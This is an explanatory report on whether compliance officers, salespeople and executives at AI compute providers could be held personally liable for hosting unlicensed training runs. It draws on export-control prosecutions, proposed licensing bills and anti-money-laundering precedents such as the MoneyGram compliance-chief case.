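# Personal liability of compliance officers and executives at compute providers

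## What would it mean to hold a person liable for hosting an unlicensed training run?

Compute providers rent out large-scale computing for artificial intelligence (AI). Some are cloud companies, such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. Others, such as CoreWeave and Lambda, specialise in hosting the chips on which developers train AI models. Researchers and some legislators have proposed requiring a licence for the largest training runs. Under such a law, a provider would have to check that its customer holds the licence, and a provider that skipped the check could host an unlicensed run. Personal liability would make a named employee or executive legally responsible for that failure, alongside the company or instead of it.

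No international licence for AI training exists yet. *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a draft US bill, the Ban Superintelligence Act, that would create a federal permit for work on advanced AI. The law firm Crowell & Moring expects pressure for rules on the most capable models but considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain under divided government (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). Most of the evidence on personal liability therefore comes from banking and other regulated trades.

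### What a licence would require, and why providers would check it

Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, outlines how a simpler duty to notify the government might develop into a licence. The developer would submit a structured case that the planned run is acceptably safe, including evidence of the model's expected capabilities and risks, details of information security and plans for testing. Nuclear regulators already ask for such safety cases. If the regulator was not convinced, the run should not go ahead.

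*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a licensing scheme built into the chips, which would not carry out a very large training run without a cryptographic licence. An authority would grant the licence after an audit and could give it an expiry date, so that it could revoke the licence by not renewing it. The provider would therefore need to check more than once, because a customer could hold a valid licence when it signs the rental contract and have none three weeks into the run.

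A training run's size is usually measured in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations the computers perform. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Four would require an authority to approve runs before training, and two would start licensing or monitoring at 10^25 FLOP. Only two include customer checks by compute providers, while seven include on-site inspectors. The fullest case for customer checks comes from work on domestic regulation.

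That case is mostly practical. Satellites reliably pick out facilities above about 10 megawatts, which Koopmanschap and Barten equate with roughly 10,000 high-end AI chips, but the images cannot show whether those chips are training an unlicensed model or serving ordinary customers. The provider is much closer to the activity, since it bills by the chip-hour and controls access to the machines. It can also cut off a rental at any time, whereas a government cannot call back a chip after export, as Egan and Heim (2023) point out in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*.

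### From bank customers to chip customers

Egan and Heim modeled their proposal on the know-your-customer rules in banking, which require a bank to establish who each customer is and who controls that customer. Microsoft had already called for something similar in AI, and Egan and Heim worked out what a provider would have to do. It would collect a customer's proof of incorporation, its registered address and the names of its directors and senior managers. It would also identify every beneficial owner, meaning anyone who exercises substantial control over the company or owns at least 25 percent of it. It would check these details against government registers, ask what the computing is for, look into any sub-letting, and monitor for use that does not fit the stated purpose. The provider would report to the government any customer who matches a high-risk profile, for instance because the source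 of their money is unclear.

Providers can do much of this with existing technology. They already count chip-hours for their invoices, and chip-hours can be converted into FLOP. Egan and Heim suggest warnings when a customer reaches, say, 50 and 80 percent of the threshold, and cutting off anyone who reaches the threshold without having passed the checks.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) widened the idea into four roles. As a securer, a provider protects models and data from theft. As a record keeper, it logs who used how much computing. As a verifier, it checks customers' identities and their claims about what they are running, and as an enforcer, it denies computing to customers who break the rules. An unlicensed run would mainly test the last two roles. The provider would ask for the licence, compare the declared job with the actual one, and refuse or stop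 the job if they do not match.

Both papers are mainly about the duties of firms. Egan and Heim, discussing compliance by providers, want regulators to show that they are willing to issue "non-trivial penalties for deliberate non-compliance". Their scheme has providers record the names of a customer's directors, but not name a responsible officer of their own. Heim and colleagues discuss spot checks on providers, whistleblower schemes and licences for providers, which are similar to the compute licence that the campaign group ControlAI has proposed. Belfield comes closest to addressing blame, writing that the labs and data centres behind a non-compliant run may incur sanctions "depending on their culpability". But a data centre has no state of mind, so somebody has to decide whose knowledge or carelessness counts.

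### Three customers and one training run

Suppose that the law requires a licence for any run of 10^25 FLOP or more. A developer without a licence sets up three shell companies, which have no real business of their own, and each rents a third of 10,000 chips from the same provider. The three companies link their chips and jointly run one training job. Each chip can do 10^15 FLOP per second, roughly the rated peak of Nvidia's H100, and the job uses 40 percent of that speed:

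10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^18 FLOP per second

10^25 ÷ (4 × 10^18) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

After 29 days the run has reached the threshold, but each customer's account is at only about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the threshold, so the warnings at 50 and 80 percent never go off. Bank customers use the same tactic, called structuring, when they split a transaction into parts that each fall below the $10,000 reporting limit.

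The result depends on how the provider counts compute, though. If it ignores the 40 percent utilization rate and multiplies chip-hours by the rated peak speed, each account appears to reach 83 percent of the threshold. The first warning then comes on day 18 and the second on day 28. But a lawful customer who used only a third of the threshold would set off the same warnings. Someone at the provider has to choose between these two methods, probably without thinking of it as a legal decision.

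Heim and colleagues consider a run spread over one provider's own data centres relatively easy to detect, because the provider holds all the records. They worry more about runs split across several providers, but argue that a threshold set slightly above current models would force a developer to find more than ten providers, since each new generation of models needs about ten times the computing of the last. That argument works for runs far above the threshold, but a run that just reaches it, like this one, needs only two or three accounts.

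The salesperson is the first person at the provider to meet the customers. Egan and Heim expect orders on this scale to be negotiated with a sales team, because large clusters are scarce and developers want fast links between their chips. In this case, the salesperson deals with three young companies that have no products and each want about 3,300 chips for the same month. He may notice that the same person is negotiating for all three, or that there is a request for a network link between them. He cannot see what the chips do afterwards, and his commission may depend on the customers signing.

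The chief compliance officer has the three customer files. Each may look complete, with incorporation papers, directors, owners and a declared purpose well below the licensing threshold. Someone who traced the ownership properly and compared the files might find a common owner, but they might not, because customers can fake much of their identity data, as Heim and colleagues acknowledge.

The head of infrastructure has the evidence that is hardest to fake. Heim and colleagues judge it very difficult or impossible for customers to alter the billing data on chips and hours, and think that disguising network traffic or chip activity would probably slow the job down. In six interviews, providers told them that companies often already collect such technical data to optimise their services. For 29 days, the three accounts would show the signs of large-scale training that the paper lists: chips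 working at a fairly constant rate, regular patterns of communication between machines, and little traffic with the outside internet. Much of the traffic would also pass between three supposedly unrelated customers, which is the most damning fact in the example. However, the head of infrastructure cannot see the customers' code or data, and he may not know whether anyone holds a licence.

The chief executive sees almost none of this unless somebody reports it. She does see the revenue, the compliance budget and perhaps a dispute in which compliance objected to a customer that sales wanted to sign. If she is at fault, it is probably for something she did long before the training run started, such as refusing to pay for a tool that compares traffic across accounts.

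Quite possibly, none of the four knows that the run is unlawful. To know that, a person must know both that the three customers have no licence and that they are running one job. The compliance officer may know only the first fact, and the head of infrastructure only the second.

### Sanctions and degrees of fault

A law could penalize these people in several ways. A regulator or court can order a person to pay a civil fine without convicting them of a crime; the compliance officer might pay one for never comparing the three files. An industry ban shuts a person out of a post or a whole sector, so the compliance officer could not take the same job at a rival provider. Prison requires a criminal conviction and would be appropriate for a salesperson who helped set up the shell companies. The employer could also withhold or reclaim pay, such as the chief executive's bonus for the quarter in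 which the run took place.

The draft Ban Superintelligence Act, as Wilkins describes it, includes 20-year prison sentences for the worst offenders and ten-year industry bans for individual employees. Employees would have to serve a ban or prison term themselves, whereas a fine loses much of its force if the company pays it for them, a practice called indemnification.

Liability also depends on the fault standard, which is the state of mind or level of carelessness that a regulator or prosecutor has to prove. Legal systems word these standards differently, but the standards can be roughly ranked from easiest to hardest to prove.

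| Fault standard | What the authority must prove | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | The unlicensed run took place within the person's area of responsibility. Fault is irrelevant. | The compliance officer is liable even though she checked everything and the ownership papers were expert forgeries. |
| Negligence | The person took less care than a reasonable person in the same job would have taken. | The compliance officer never noticed that the three files named the same owner. |
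| Recklessness | The person saw a serious risk and unreasonably went ahead anyway. | The head of infrastructure suspects a joint run after an alert about traffic between the accounts, and switches the alert off. |
| Knowledge | The person was aware of the facts that made the run unlawful. | The salesperson learns that the three customers are one developer without a licence, and signs. |
| Intent | The person acted in order to bring the unlicensed run about. | The chief executive suggests the split into three companies so that the run will escape the check. |

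The choice of liability standard greatly affects who is held liable. Under a knowledge standard, all four people might escape liability if each knew only some of the facts, and a manager who fears prosecution has a reason not to learn the rest. Under strict liability, the compliance officer is liable even if the forgery would have fooled anyone.

### Two opposed claims

The case for holding individuals liable starts from the claim that companies treat fines as a cost of business. The run in the example takes about 6.9 million chip-hours, which earns the provider about $14 million at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour. If regulators caught one such run in ten, they would have to fine the company about $140 million each time for the expected fine to match the rent. Shareholders would bear that loss, and the salesperson might well keep his commission.

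Banking history gives this claim only partial support. US regulators did not enforce the reporting duties in the Bank Secrecy Act, the country's main anti-money-laundering law, from 1972 to 1985, and Egan and Heim report that few banks complied. Then a $500,000 penalty on the Bank of Boston led to a sharp increase in reporting. So one fine, which was not enormous, changed how other firms behaved. But those banks had gone more than a decade without enforcement, so their reaction to a first fine doesn't show how companies behave once they have learned to budget for fines.

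Opponents claim that personal liability produces scapegoats and needless refusals. The compliance officer signed all three files, so an investigator would find her name most easily, even if the chief executive had turned down the tool that would have exposed the run. She might also refuse honest start-ups for fear of liability, because many of them look like shell companies, with no product, foreign investors and a sudden need for thousands of chips.

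Automated checks do not solve this problem. Heim and colleagues cite software that distinguished types of AI workload with 95 percent accuracy in research conditions, but they warn that even a 5 percent error rate may be prohibitively high in practice, given the possible consequences of a false report to a regulator. If errors at that rate fell on lawful customers, five in every hundred would be wrongly flagged. A manager who risks a ban for accepting an unlawful customer, but no penalty for refusing a lawful one, has little reason to investigate those five before turning them away.

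## Who at a compute provider can be punished today, and what would pending bills change?

As of December 2026, no prosecutor can charge any of the four people in the shell-company example with hosting an unlicensed training run, because no such licence exists. The United States does require a licence to export the most advanced AI chips to China, and prosecutors have used that rule to charge a company co-founder, several business owners and the brokers who worked with them. Those defendants dealt in hardware and did not rent it out, but their cases are the closest thing to a record of whom governments charge over AI computing power and what they have to prove.

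### What a prosecutor has to prove under export-control law

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the US government its power to license exports of sensitive technology. An individual who wilfully violates it, or wilfully conspires or helps to do so, faces up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. Carelessness does not count as wilfulness, because a prosecutor generally has to prove that the person knew the conduct was unlawful, though not that they knew which regulation it broke.

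Civil penalties are easier to impose because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs the controls, can usually fine a person without proving that they knew about the violation. The maximum fine is $300,000, adjusted each year for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction if that is more. BIS can also bar a person from exporting, which would end a career selling servers abroad. The act covers anyone who permits or approves a prohibited export, as well as the exporter, so a manager who approved an illegal sale in good faith could, in theory, owe a large fine.

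Some export rules apply only when the seller knows a particular fact, such as a customer's military purpose. The regulations define knowledge to include awareness of a high probability that the fact is true, and officials can infer that awareness if the seller consciously disregarded known facts or wilfully avoided learning more. This partly addresses the concern that managers could escape liability by not looking. If a similar rule covered hosting, the head of infrastructure who switches off an alert about traffic between the three accounts might well count as knowing. The compliance officer who never thought to compare the three files probably would not, because she did not deliberately avoid learning about the connection.

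### The Super Micro indictment

Super Micro Computer (Supermicro) is a Californian company that builds servers with Nvidia chips for AI data centres and cloud computing. On 19 March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York unsealed an indictment of three people linked to it, summarised in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw was a co-founder, board member and senior vice president for business development. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang worked in the Taiwan office. Prosecutors describe him as a general manager, while Supermicro describes him as a sales manager in *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026). Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker.

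Prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang directed executives of a company in Southeast Asia to order servers as if for the company's own use. The servers, many of them assembled in the United States, typically went to Super Micro's facilities in Taiwan and then to the Southeast Asian company. A logistics firm then allegedly repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. Neither the defendants nor Super Micro held an export licence. According to the Justice Department, the Southeast Asian company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. The department alleges that at least $510 million worth went to China within a few weeks in April and May 2025. The $2.5 billion figure refers to the purchases, though news reports often give it as the amount diverted.

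Super Micro had a compliance team, and in August 2025 the company audited a warehouse where the customer was supposedly keeping its servers. Prosecutors allege that the real machines were already in China by then and that the defendants had set out non-working replicas in their place. The defendants allegedly staged thousands of replicas over the course of the scheme. They also allegedly helped prepare false documents that named the Southeast Asian company as the final user, so that Super Micro would approve the orders internally.

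Some of the dummies were allegedly brought out again for a Commerce Department inspection. Prosecutors say surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker using a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers. Sun also made false statements to a Commerce officer during the inspection, according to the indictment as described in The Indian Express's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*.

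Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice. A court is due to sentence him on 8 September 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is free on a $5 million bond. The court had set his trial for 2 November 2026, but Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer as Singapore probes alleged diversion* still described the allegations as not established in court in the middle of that month. Chang is a fugitive. For each of the three, the export-control count carries up to 20 years in prison, and the original smuggling and fraud counts carry up to five years each.

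US prosecutors have so far charged the three men but not Super Micro, whereas the usual complaint about corporate crime is that the company pays a fine and no individual is punished. Super Micro told AP that the men's alleged conduct broke its policies and compliance controls, and it has since cut ties with all of them. Shareholders have sued the company, and Singapore's home affairs ministry announced in November that it was investigating Super Micro too. The ministry complained of limited cooperation, which the company disputes.

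Prosecutors describe the compliance staff only as people the defendants set out to deceive. An auditor who tried to switch on a few machines might have caught the trick, but nobody is charged with auditing badly. The alleged deception came from the sales side of the business, where the salesperson in the shell-company example also works. A compute provider keeps its chips in its own building, so dummy servers wouldn't fool it. Someone would have to deceive it with ownership papers and a false account of what the chips were doing.

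### Deliberate smugglers and careless checkers

On 1 October 2026, authorities arrested Greg Lui, the owner of a technology company in California's San Gabriel Valley. The U.S. Department of Justice accuses him of smuggling more than $300 million worth of servers to China, using false paperwork and shipments through third countries (*California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million*, 2026). The FBI alleges that he sold the servers to the Chinese government. These claims remain allegations. Lui faces three counts, including conspiracy to violate the Export Control Reform Act, and his first court appearance was scheduled for the afternoon of his arrest.

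An earlier investigation, Operation Gatekeeper, has produced convictions. Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports. *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of Texas, says they exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips*, from Covering Katy News, reports that Hsu had acknowledged in writing that such products could not be exported without a licence, which is strong evidence of wilfulness.

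Hao Global also looks much like one of the three shell companies. Hsu founded it in 2014 and left it inactive until October 2024, when he began using it to buy chips, operating out of a vacant office suite with a fake address. A careful supplier might have noticed, but the person who pleaded guilty was Hsu, the customer who had lied.

In the same investigation, prosecutors charged Benlin Yuan, the chief executive of a Virginia IT company whose parent company is in Beijing. They accuse him of helping to recruit inspectors for mislabelled chips and telling them not to reveal that the chips were going to China. He could face 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. Yuan is the kind of senior manager supporters of personal liability have in mind, but he too is accused of taking part in a deception.

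In all these American cases, the government has accused the defendants of deliberate diversion, not of checking a customer badly. The cases show that prosecutors will seek long prison terms for insiders who knowingly break a licensing rule. They would be a fair precedent for a salesperson who helped set up the shell companies, but they don't show how a court would treat the compliance officer who missed the common owner.

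A Singaporean case comes a little closer to compute providers. Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls, so its prosecutors have relied on fraud and money-laundering law. They have charged Alan Wei, Aaron Woon and Jenny Lim, who were key officers of three related companies, including Aperia Cloud Services (II) (Singapore Police Force, *Four individuals face additional charges and four companies face charges*, 2026). The police allege that Lim, the chief financial officer of another of the three, Aperia International, conspired with Wei and Woon to deceive the server maker Dell with false statements (Singapore Police Force, *Fourth Individual Charged In Relation To The Case Involving Fraud*, 2026). The charges concern how the group obtained servers, not what anyone later ran on them.

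Prosecutors added a fifth defendant, Shi Bingzhe, on 13 November 2026. He was a director of one company and the chief operating officer of another, and the two companies bought 917 servers from Aperia International for more than $100 million. AsiaOne, in *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026), describes his 41 charges as consenting to fraud by false representation. But Fakti, a Bulgarian news site, in *Fifth Defendant in Nvidia Chip Case in Singapore*, describes them as acquiring the proceeds of crime, each punishable by up to ten years in prison. Fakti also reports that the police allege the two companies had "reasonable grounds to believe" that the servers were criminal proceeds.

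"Reasonable grounds to believe" is a lower standard than knowledge, because a company can have reasonable grounds to believe something that its managers never considered. If the reported wording is right and the court convicts, the case would show how a director can face prison over goods that someone else obtained dishonestly. The next hearing is on 4 January 2027.

### Renting out computing is not exporting it

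An American company needs an export licence to sell a thousand restricted chips to a developer in Shanghai. If the developer instead rents the same chips in a Virginia data centre, they stay in the United States, and BIS has long treated such rentals as a service rather than an export of the chips. None of the defendants above is charged with renting out computing.

BIS narrowed this gap in May 2025, when it warned in a policy statement that Americans may need a licence to support training an AI model for a company headquartered in China or certain other countries. The warning applies if they know the model will be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. In principle, this already covers a compute provider's own staff, so an American head of infrastructure who knowingly hosted such a training run could face the same 20 years in prison as a smuggler. But the rule depends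 on who the customer is and what the model is for, regardless of the run's size.

When the US government has acted against a compute provider, it has targeted the firm. Megaspeed is a Singapore cloud company that offers access to Nvidia systems. Khaleej Times' *What is Megaspeed?* (2026) reports that its assets grew from $33 million in 2023 to $3 billion in 2024. US officials suspected it of helping China obtain restricted chips. In November 2026 the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six affiliates on its Entity List, a trade blacklist. American suppliers need a licence to sell to companies on the list and should expect to be refused.

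Chris McGuire, a former White House official, argues that the listing will have almost no effect because the department left out a designation that would have extended it to chips made abroad. Tom's Hardware, in *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*, says a separate worldwide rule already covers the most advanced of those chips. Either way, the listing does not penalize any manager, so an executive could leave a blacklisted company and run another one.

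Two American proposals would bring compute rentals under closer control. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a customer-identification rule for cloud companies. The rule would have required providers to determine which customers were foreign, verify those customers' identities and beneficial owners, and certify their procedures to the department each year. Providers would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could be used in cyberattacks. The rule is fairly close to the scheme Egan and Heim designed, except that it covers only foreign customers and has no licence for the provider to check.

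The proposal rests on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which allows up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine for an individual who wilfully breaks a rule made under it. A compliance officer who knowingly certified a sham programme would risk these penalties. An officer who honestly ran a mediocre programme would not face prison, although civil fines under the act do not require wilfulness.

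The Biden administration left office in January 2025 without issuing a final rule. President Trump then revoked the executive order behind the AI-reporting part. The customer-identification part is based on a separate order that Trump signed in January 2021.

The Remote Access Security Act would take a more direct route by letting BIS control remote access to restricted chips as it controls exports. The House passed the bill in January 2026, but it still needs the Senate's approval and the president's signature. The Export Control Reform Act's existing penalties for individuals would apply, including civil fines without proof of fault. On a rental worth $14 million, like the one in the shell-company example, the maximum civil fine would be $28 million. But the bill covers only access by certain foreign persons, so an American developer hiding behind three American shell companies would fall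 outside it.

### Managers of cloud companies under European cybersecurity law

The European Union's NIS2 directive already makes managers of large compute providers personally answerable for cybersecurity. The directive, which member states had to write into national law by October 2024, explicitly covers cloud companies and data-centre operators. Article 20 requires a company's management body to approve and oversee its cybersecurity measures and undergo training. Member states must ensure that members of the management body can be held liable for the company's infringements.

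Article 32 adds a form of industry ban for executives at the largest and most important companies, which the directive calls essential entities. If other measures fail, the authority sets a deadline for the company to fix the problem. If the company misses it, the authority can ask for a temporary ban on its chief executive or legal representative holding a managerial role there. The ban lasts only until the company complies, so it works more as pressure than as punishment. Unlike the ten-year industry bans in the draft that Wilkins describes, it does not stop the executive from managing another company.

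NIS2 leaves the fault standard largely to national law, so a manager might be liable for carelessness in some countries but not others. The directive itself would not cover the unlicensed run in any of them, because the duties behind these sanctions concern the protection of networks and data, and a customer who quietly trains a model on rented chips does not breach them. NIS2 covers the provider only in the role that Heim and colleagues call "securer".

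The directive is useful mainly as a model. If the EU adopted a training licence, legislators could add licence checks to the duties that the management body must approve and oversee. The chief executive who refused to pay for the traffic-comparison tool would then be easier to hold liable than under any American law, because overseeing the checks would be part of her legal duties. Nobody would have to prove that she knew about the three customers.

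### The British bill on superintelligence

Pending bills go much further on penalties, but most are written with developers in mind. The most detailed is the UK Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel was due to present on 8 September 2026. ControlAI drafted it with help from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg (ControlAI, *UK ASI Draft Bill*).

Sobel's bill will probably not become law, because it is a private member's bill and such bills rarely pass, according to Out-Law News' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. The government will not back it, although ministers are considering narrower measures on national-security risks (Figueiredo, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, 2026). Campaigners often use such bills to draw attention to an issue (MLex, *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group*, 2026).

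The published draft, ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, may differ in places from the text before parliament. The draft bans the development of superintelligence, which it defines as an AI system that can seriously damage the country's security because it can overpower or evade the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. It does not require a licence for training or set a threshold in FLOP.

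Clause 12 covers compute providers. The home secretary would have to classify AI computing power as a "precursor resource" and could designate the companies that supply it. A designated provider would have to keep a register of its customers, how much computing each one has and what it is for, "so far as is known to the provider". It would also have to send the government regular returns on its largest customers. Any provider, designated or not, would have to report a suspicion that a customer is using its computing for an offence under the act.

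A provider that knows little about a customer's purpose has little to record under these duties, and a customer using three shell companies would appear as three modest entries. A provider that breaks the duties without reasonable excuse owes a civil penalty. The draft does not extend that penalty to the provider's managers, because its clause on individual liability applies only to offences, and keeping a poor register is not an offence. It is an offence to give the government false information in order to hide relevant facts, and a person who does so could go to prison for up to two years.

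The main offence, in clause 7, is developing superintelligence or helping others to develop it, either intentionally or with reckless disregard for the risk. An individual could go to prison for life, and a company could pay £18 million or 10 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.

The drafters define reckless disregard loosely. There must have been a substantial risk, and the person must have either gone ahead despite it or "failed to give due consideration" to it, where a reasonable person with the same knowledge and resources would have done neither. Someone who never thought about the risk can therefore qualify. Most lawyers would call that negligence, which is one level of fault below recklessness.

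Clause 22 also treats an individual as having committed an offence if they are "wholly or partly responsible" for another person's offence or take part in activities that contribute to it. The draft does not explain whether "responsible" means that someone caused the offence or merely that it happened in their department. On the broader reading, the clause could cover a manager because of their job title alone.

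To avoid liability, the individual must show three things: that they did not intend to take part in anything that might contribute to an offence, that they could not reasonably have known they were doing so, and that they took all reasonable steps to avoid it. British courts sometimes soften rules that make defendants prove their innocence, but on its face this one is severe. The compliance officer would need this defence if the three customers' run really did advance superintelligence. She would have a good one if expert forgeries had deceived her. But if the same owner's name was in all three files and she never compared them, she would fail on the second point and probably on the third. Her maximum sentence would be the same as that of the developer who set out to build the system.

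When sentencing, a court would have to consider each offender's role, seniority and efforts to prevent the harm. The draft also requires the government to create a whistleblowing scheme with immunity for people who report in good faith and took reasonable steps to prevent the breach. A head of infrastructure who saw suspicious traffic between the accounts would therefore have a strong reason to report it.

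The part of the draft that best fits compute providers has had little attention. It would let the home secretary order a company to stop an activity or switch off specified equipment if she reasonably believed that someone had broken the act, or was likely to, and that continuing would add to the risk of superintelligence. Ignoring such an order without reasonable excuse would be an offence punishable by up to two years in prison, and clause 22 would extend the offence to the individuals responsible. If a notice arrived on day 20 and the head of infrastructure left the machines running until day 29, he would have failed to follow an order, and a court would not have to decide what he should have guessed about three customers.

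### American bills and looser proposals

In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a ban with a similar aim. According to a one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would forbid anyone to develop or deploy superintelligence, and would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules and a review process in place. Anyone who tried to violate or circumvent these restrictions could go to prison for up to 20 years. A company would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution.

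The summary does not define advanced AI development, state a fault standard or mention compute providers. The word "attempts" suggests that the ban requires intent, since American law generally does not recognize accidental attempts. A provider neither develops nor deploys the model, so its staff would mainly be at risk for helping a customer get round the ban. Federal law already treats anyone who knowingly helps commit a federal crime as guilty of that crime. The salesperson who advised the developer to split its order would therefore be at serious risk of prosecution, while the compliance officer who missed the split probably would not.

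Sanders and Casar compare their 20-year maximum to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The comparison fits a developer who is secretly building something catastrophic much better than a cloud company's employee who approved an incomplete customer file. To punish that employee, a legislature would need a second, lighter offence. The similarly named draft that Wilkins describes includes a federal permit, which makes it closer to licensing.

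One proposal that no legislator has yet turned into a bill, ControlAI's *A Narrow Path* (2024), would require a licence to operate a computing cluster above 10^17 FLOP per second. That is 100 chips at 10^15 FLOP per second each, so the provider in the shell-company example would be a hundred times over the threshold with the 10,000 chips it rented to the three customers. The provider would hold the licence, and a regulator could threaten to withdraw it over poor customer checks without having to show that any particular run was unlawful. That threat would worry a chief executive even if she faced no personal penalty, since losing the licence would close the business.

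In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, proposes strict liability, which applies even without fault, for those who train or operate AI systems that are highly capable, general and autonomous. Executives and board members would be personally liable only for gross negligence or wilful misconduct, with criminal penalties in the worst cases. This design is more graduated than either superintelligence bill. But liability arises only when the system causes harm, so the provider's executives would owe nothing if the unlicensed model did no damage or if authorities seized it on day 30. A court might also find that renting out chips is not training.

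The table applies each law and proposal to the three shell companies. The developer and provider are both American unless otherwise noted.

| Law or proposal | Status | Fault standard and personal penalty | Three shell companies, one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export Control Reform Act (US) | In force | Wilful violation: up to 20 years and $1 million. Civil fines usually need no proof of fault. | Nobody is liable, because the chips stay where they are. Staff who knowingly supported a Chinese military-intelligence model could be. |
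| Cloud customer-identification rule (US) | Proposed January 2024; the Biden administration issued no final rule | Wilful violation: up to 20 years and $1 million. Civil fines need no wilfulness. | Nobody is liable. With foreign customers, the risk is greatest for a compliance officer who knowingly certifies sham checks. |
| Remote Access Security Act (US) | Passed the House in January 2026 | Same as the Export Control Reform Act | Nobody is liable. If a foreign developer under the controls were behind the three companies, a salesperson who knew it could go to prison. |
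| NIS2 directive (EU) | In force, through national laws | National law sets the fault standard. Managers can be liable, and chief executives can face a temporary ban. | Nobody is liable even at a European provider, because a missing training licence is not a cybersecurity failure. |
| Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill (UK) | Introduced September 2026; no government backing | Intent or loosely defined recklessness: up to life. Ignoring a shutdown order: up to two years. | At a British provider, nobody is liable for the missing licence alone. If the run advanced superintelligence, all four might have to prove their innocence. |
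| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (US) | Announced by Sanders and Casar in a published summary | Attempting to violate or circumvent the ban: up to 20 years | A salesperson or chief executive who helped to split the order is at risk if the ban or the pause covers the run. An honest but careless compliance officer probably is not. |
| ControlAI's compute licence | Proposal only | A licence for the operator; no separate fault standard for staff | The provider needs its own licence and could lose it. |
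| Aguirre's liability scheme | Proposal only | Gross negligence or wilful misconduct by executives and board members, with criminal penalties in the worst cases | The chief executive is at risk only if the model causes harm, her fault was serious and hosting counts as training. |

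## When have anti-money-laundering authorities penalised compliance chiefs personally?

A compliance officer at a compute provider who carelessly misses the common owner of three shell companies has little to fear from most of the laws in the table above, but a compliance officer at an American bank has more to fear. The Bank Secrecy Act requires banks, stockbrokers and money-transfer companies, among others, to run a working anti-money-laundering programme, with written policies and controls, a named compliance officer, staff training and independent testing. Firms must also file a suspicious-activity report with the government when a transaction looks as though it may involve crime. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury, can enforce these duties without proving that anyone at the firm laundered money.

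The act's civil penalties apply to firms and to any partner, director, officer or employee who wilfully violates it. In criminal cases, "wilfully" means much the same as in export-control law, but in civil cases FinCEN and the courts use a broader meaning that includes recklessness and deliberately avoiding the facts. FinCEN can therefore penalise a manager who saw a serious risk and let it continue, even if nobody can show that the manager knew this was illegal. A criminal conviction can bring five years in prison, or ten in aggravated cases. Since 2021, a convicted employee has also had to repay bonuses from around the time of the offence.

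### Thomas Haider and the 49 outlets

MoneyGram transfers money through a worldwide network of outlets run by independent agents. Thomas Haider was its chief compliance officer from 2003 until May 2008, and FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2014) also lists him as senior vice president of government affairs. He oversaw the fraud department, which collected thousands of customer complaints, and the department that filed suspicious-activity reports. When FinCEN announced its penalty, it explained that the complaints came from people, often elderly, who had sent money in advance to collect a lottery prize or a guaranteed loan that did not exist. Some of the outlets took part in the fraud.

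*Acting Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Settlement Of Bank Secrecy Act Suit*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, gives the fullest account of Haider's response. Haider accepted responsibility for the conduct it describes. In 2006 and 2007, MoneyGram's fraud department proposed a policy for disciplining or closing outlets with a high risk of fraud, and Haider had a draft by March 2007. The sales department objected, and the company adopted no such policy while he worked there.

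In April 2007, MoneyGram's fraud department recommended closing specific Canadian outlets. Its director gave Haider and other senior managers spreadsheets on 49 of them, which accounted for about 58 percent of all reported fraud on MoneyGram transfers to Canada over six months. Each had features that Haider and his staff regarded as strong signs of complicity. James Ugoh owned or ran four of these outlets, which had accumulated 150 fraud reports and more than $300,000 in customer losses in those six months. He later pleaded guilty to fraud-related crimes and admitted that almost all the money his outlets received came from fraud.

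Haider had the final say on closing outlets over fraud or money laundering. After pushback from the sales department, he left the vast majority of the 49 open.

He had also set up the compliance programme so that the analysts who filed suspicious-activity reports did not generally see the fraud department's totals for each outlet, so an analyst could review a transfer through one of Ugoh's shops without learning how many victims had complained about that shop. MoneyGram filed no reports on numerous outlets with a disproportionate number of complaints, audited many of them inadequately and let some of the agents open more outlets.

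### A million-dollar penalty and a court ruling

MoneyGram settled first. In November 2012, it admitted that it had wilfully failed to run an effective anti-money-laundering programme and agreed to forfeit $100 million. On 18 December 2014, more than six years after Haider had left the company, FinCEN assessed a $1 million penalty against him and asked a court to bar him from working for any financial institution.

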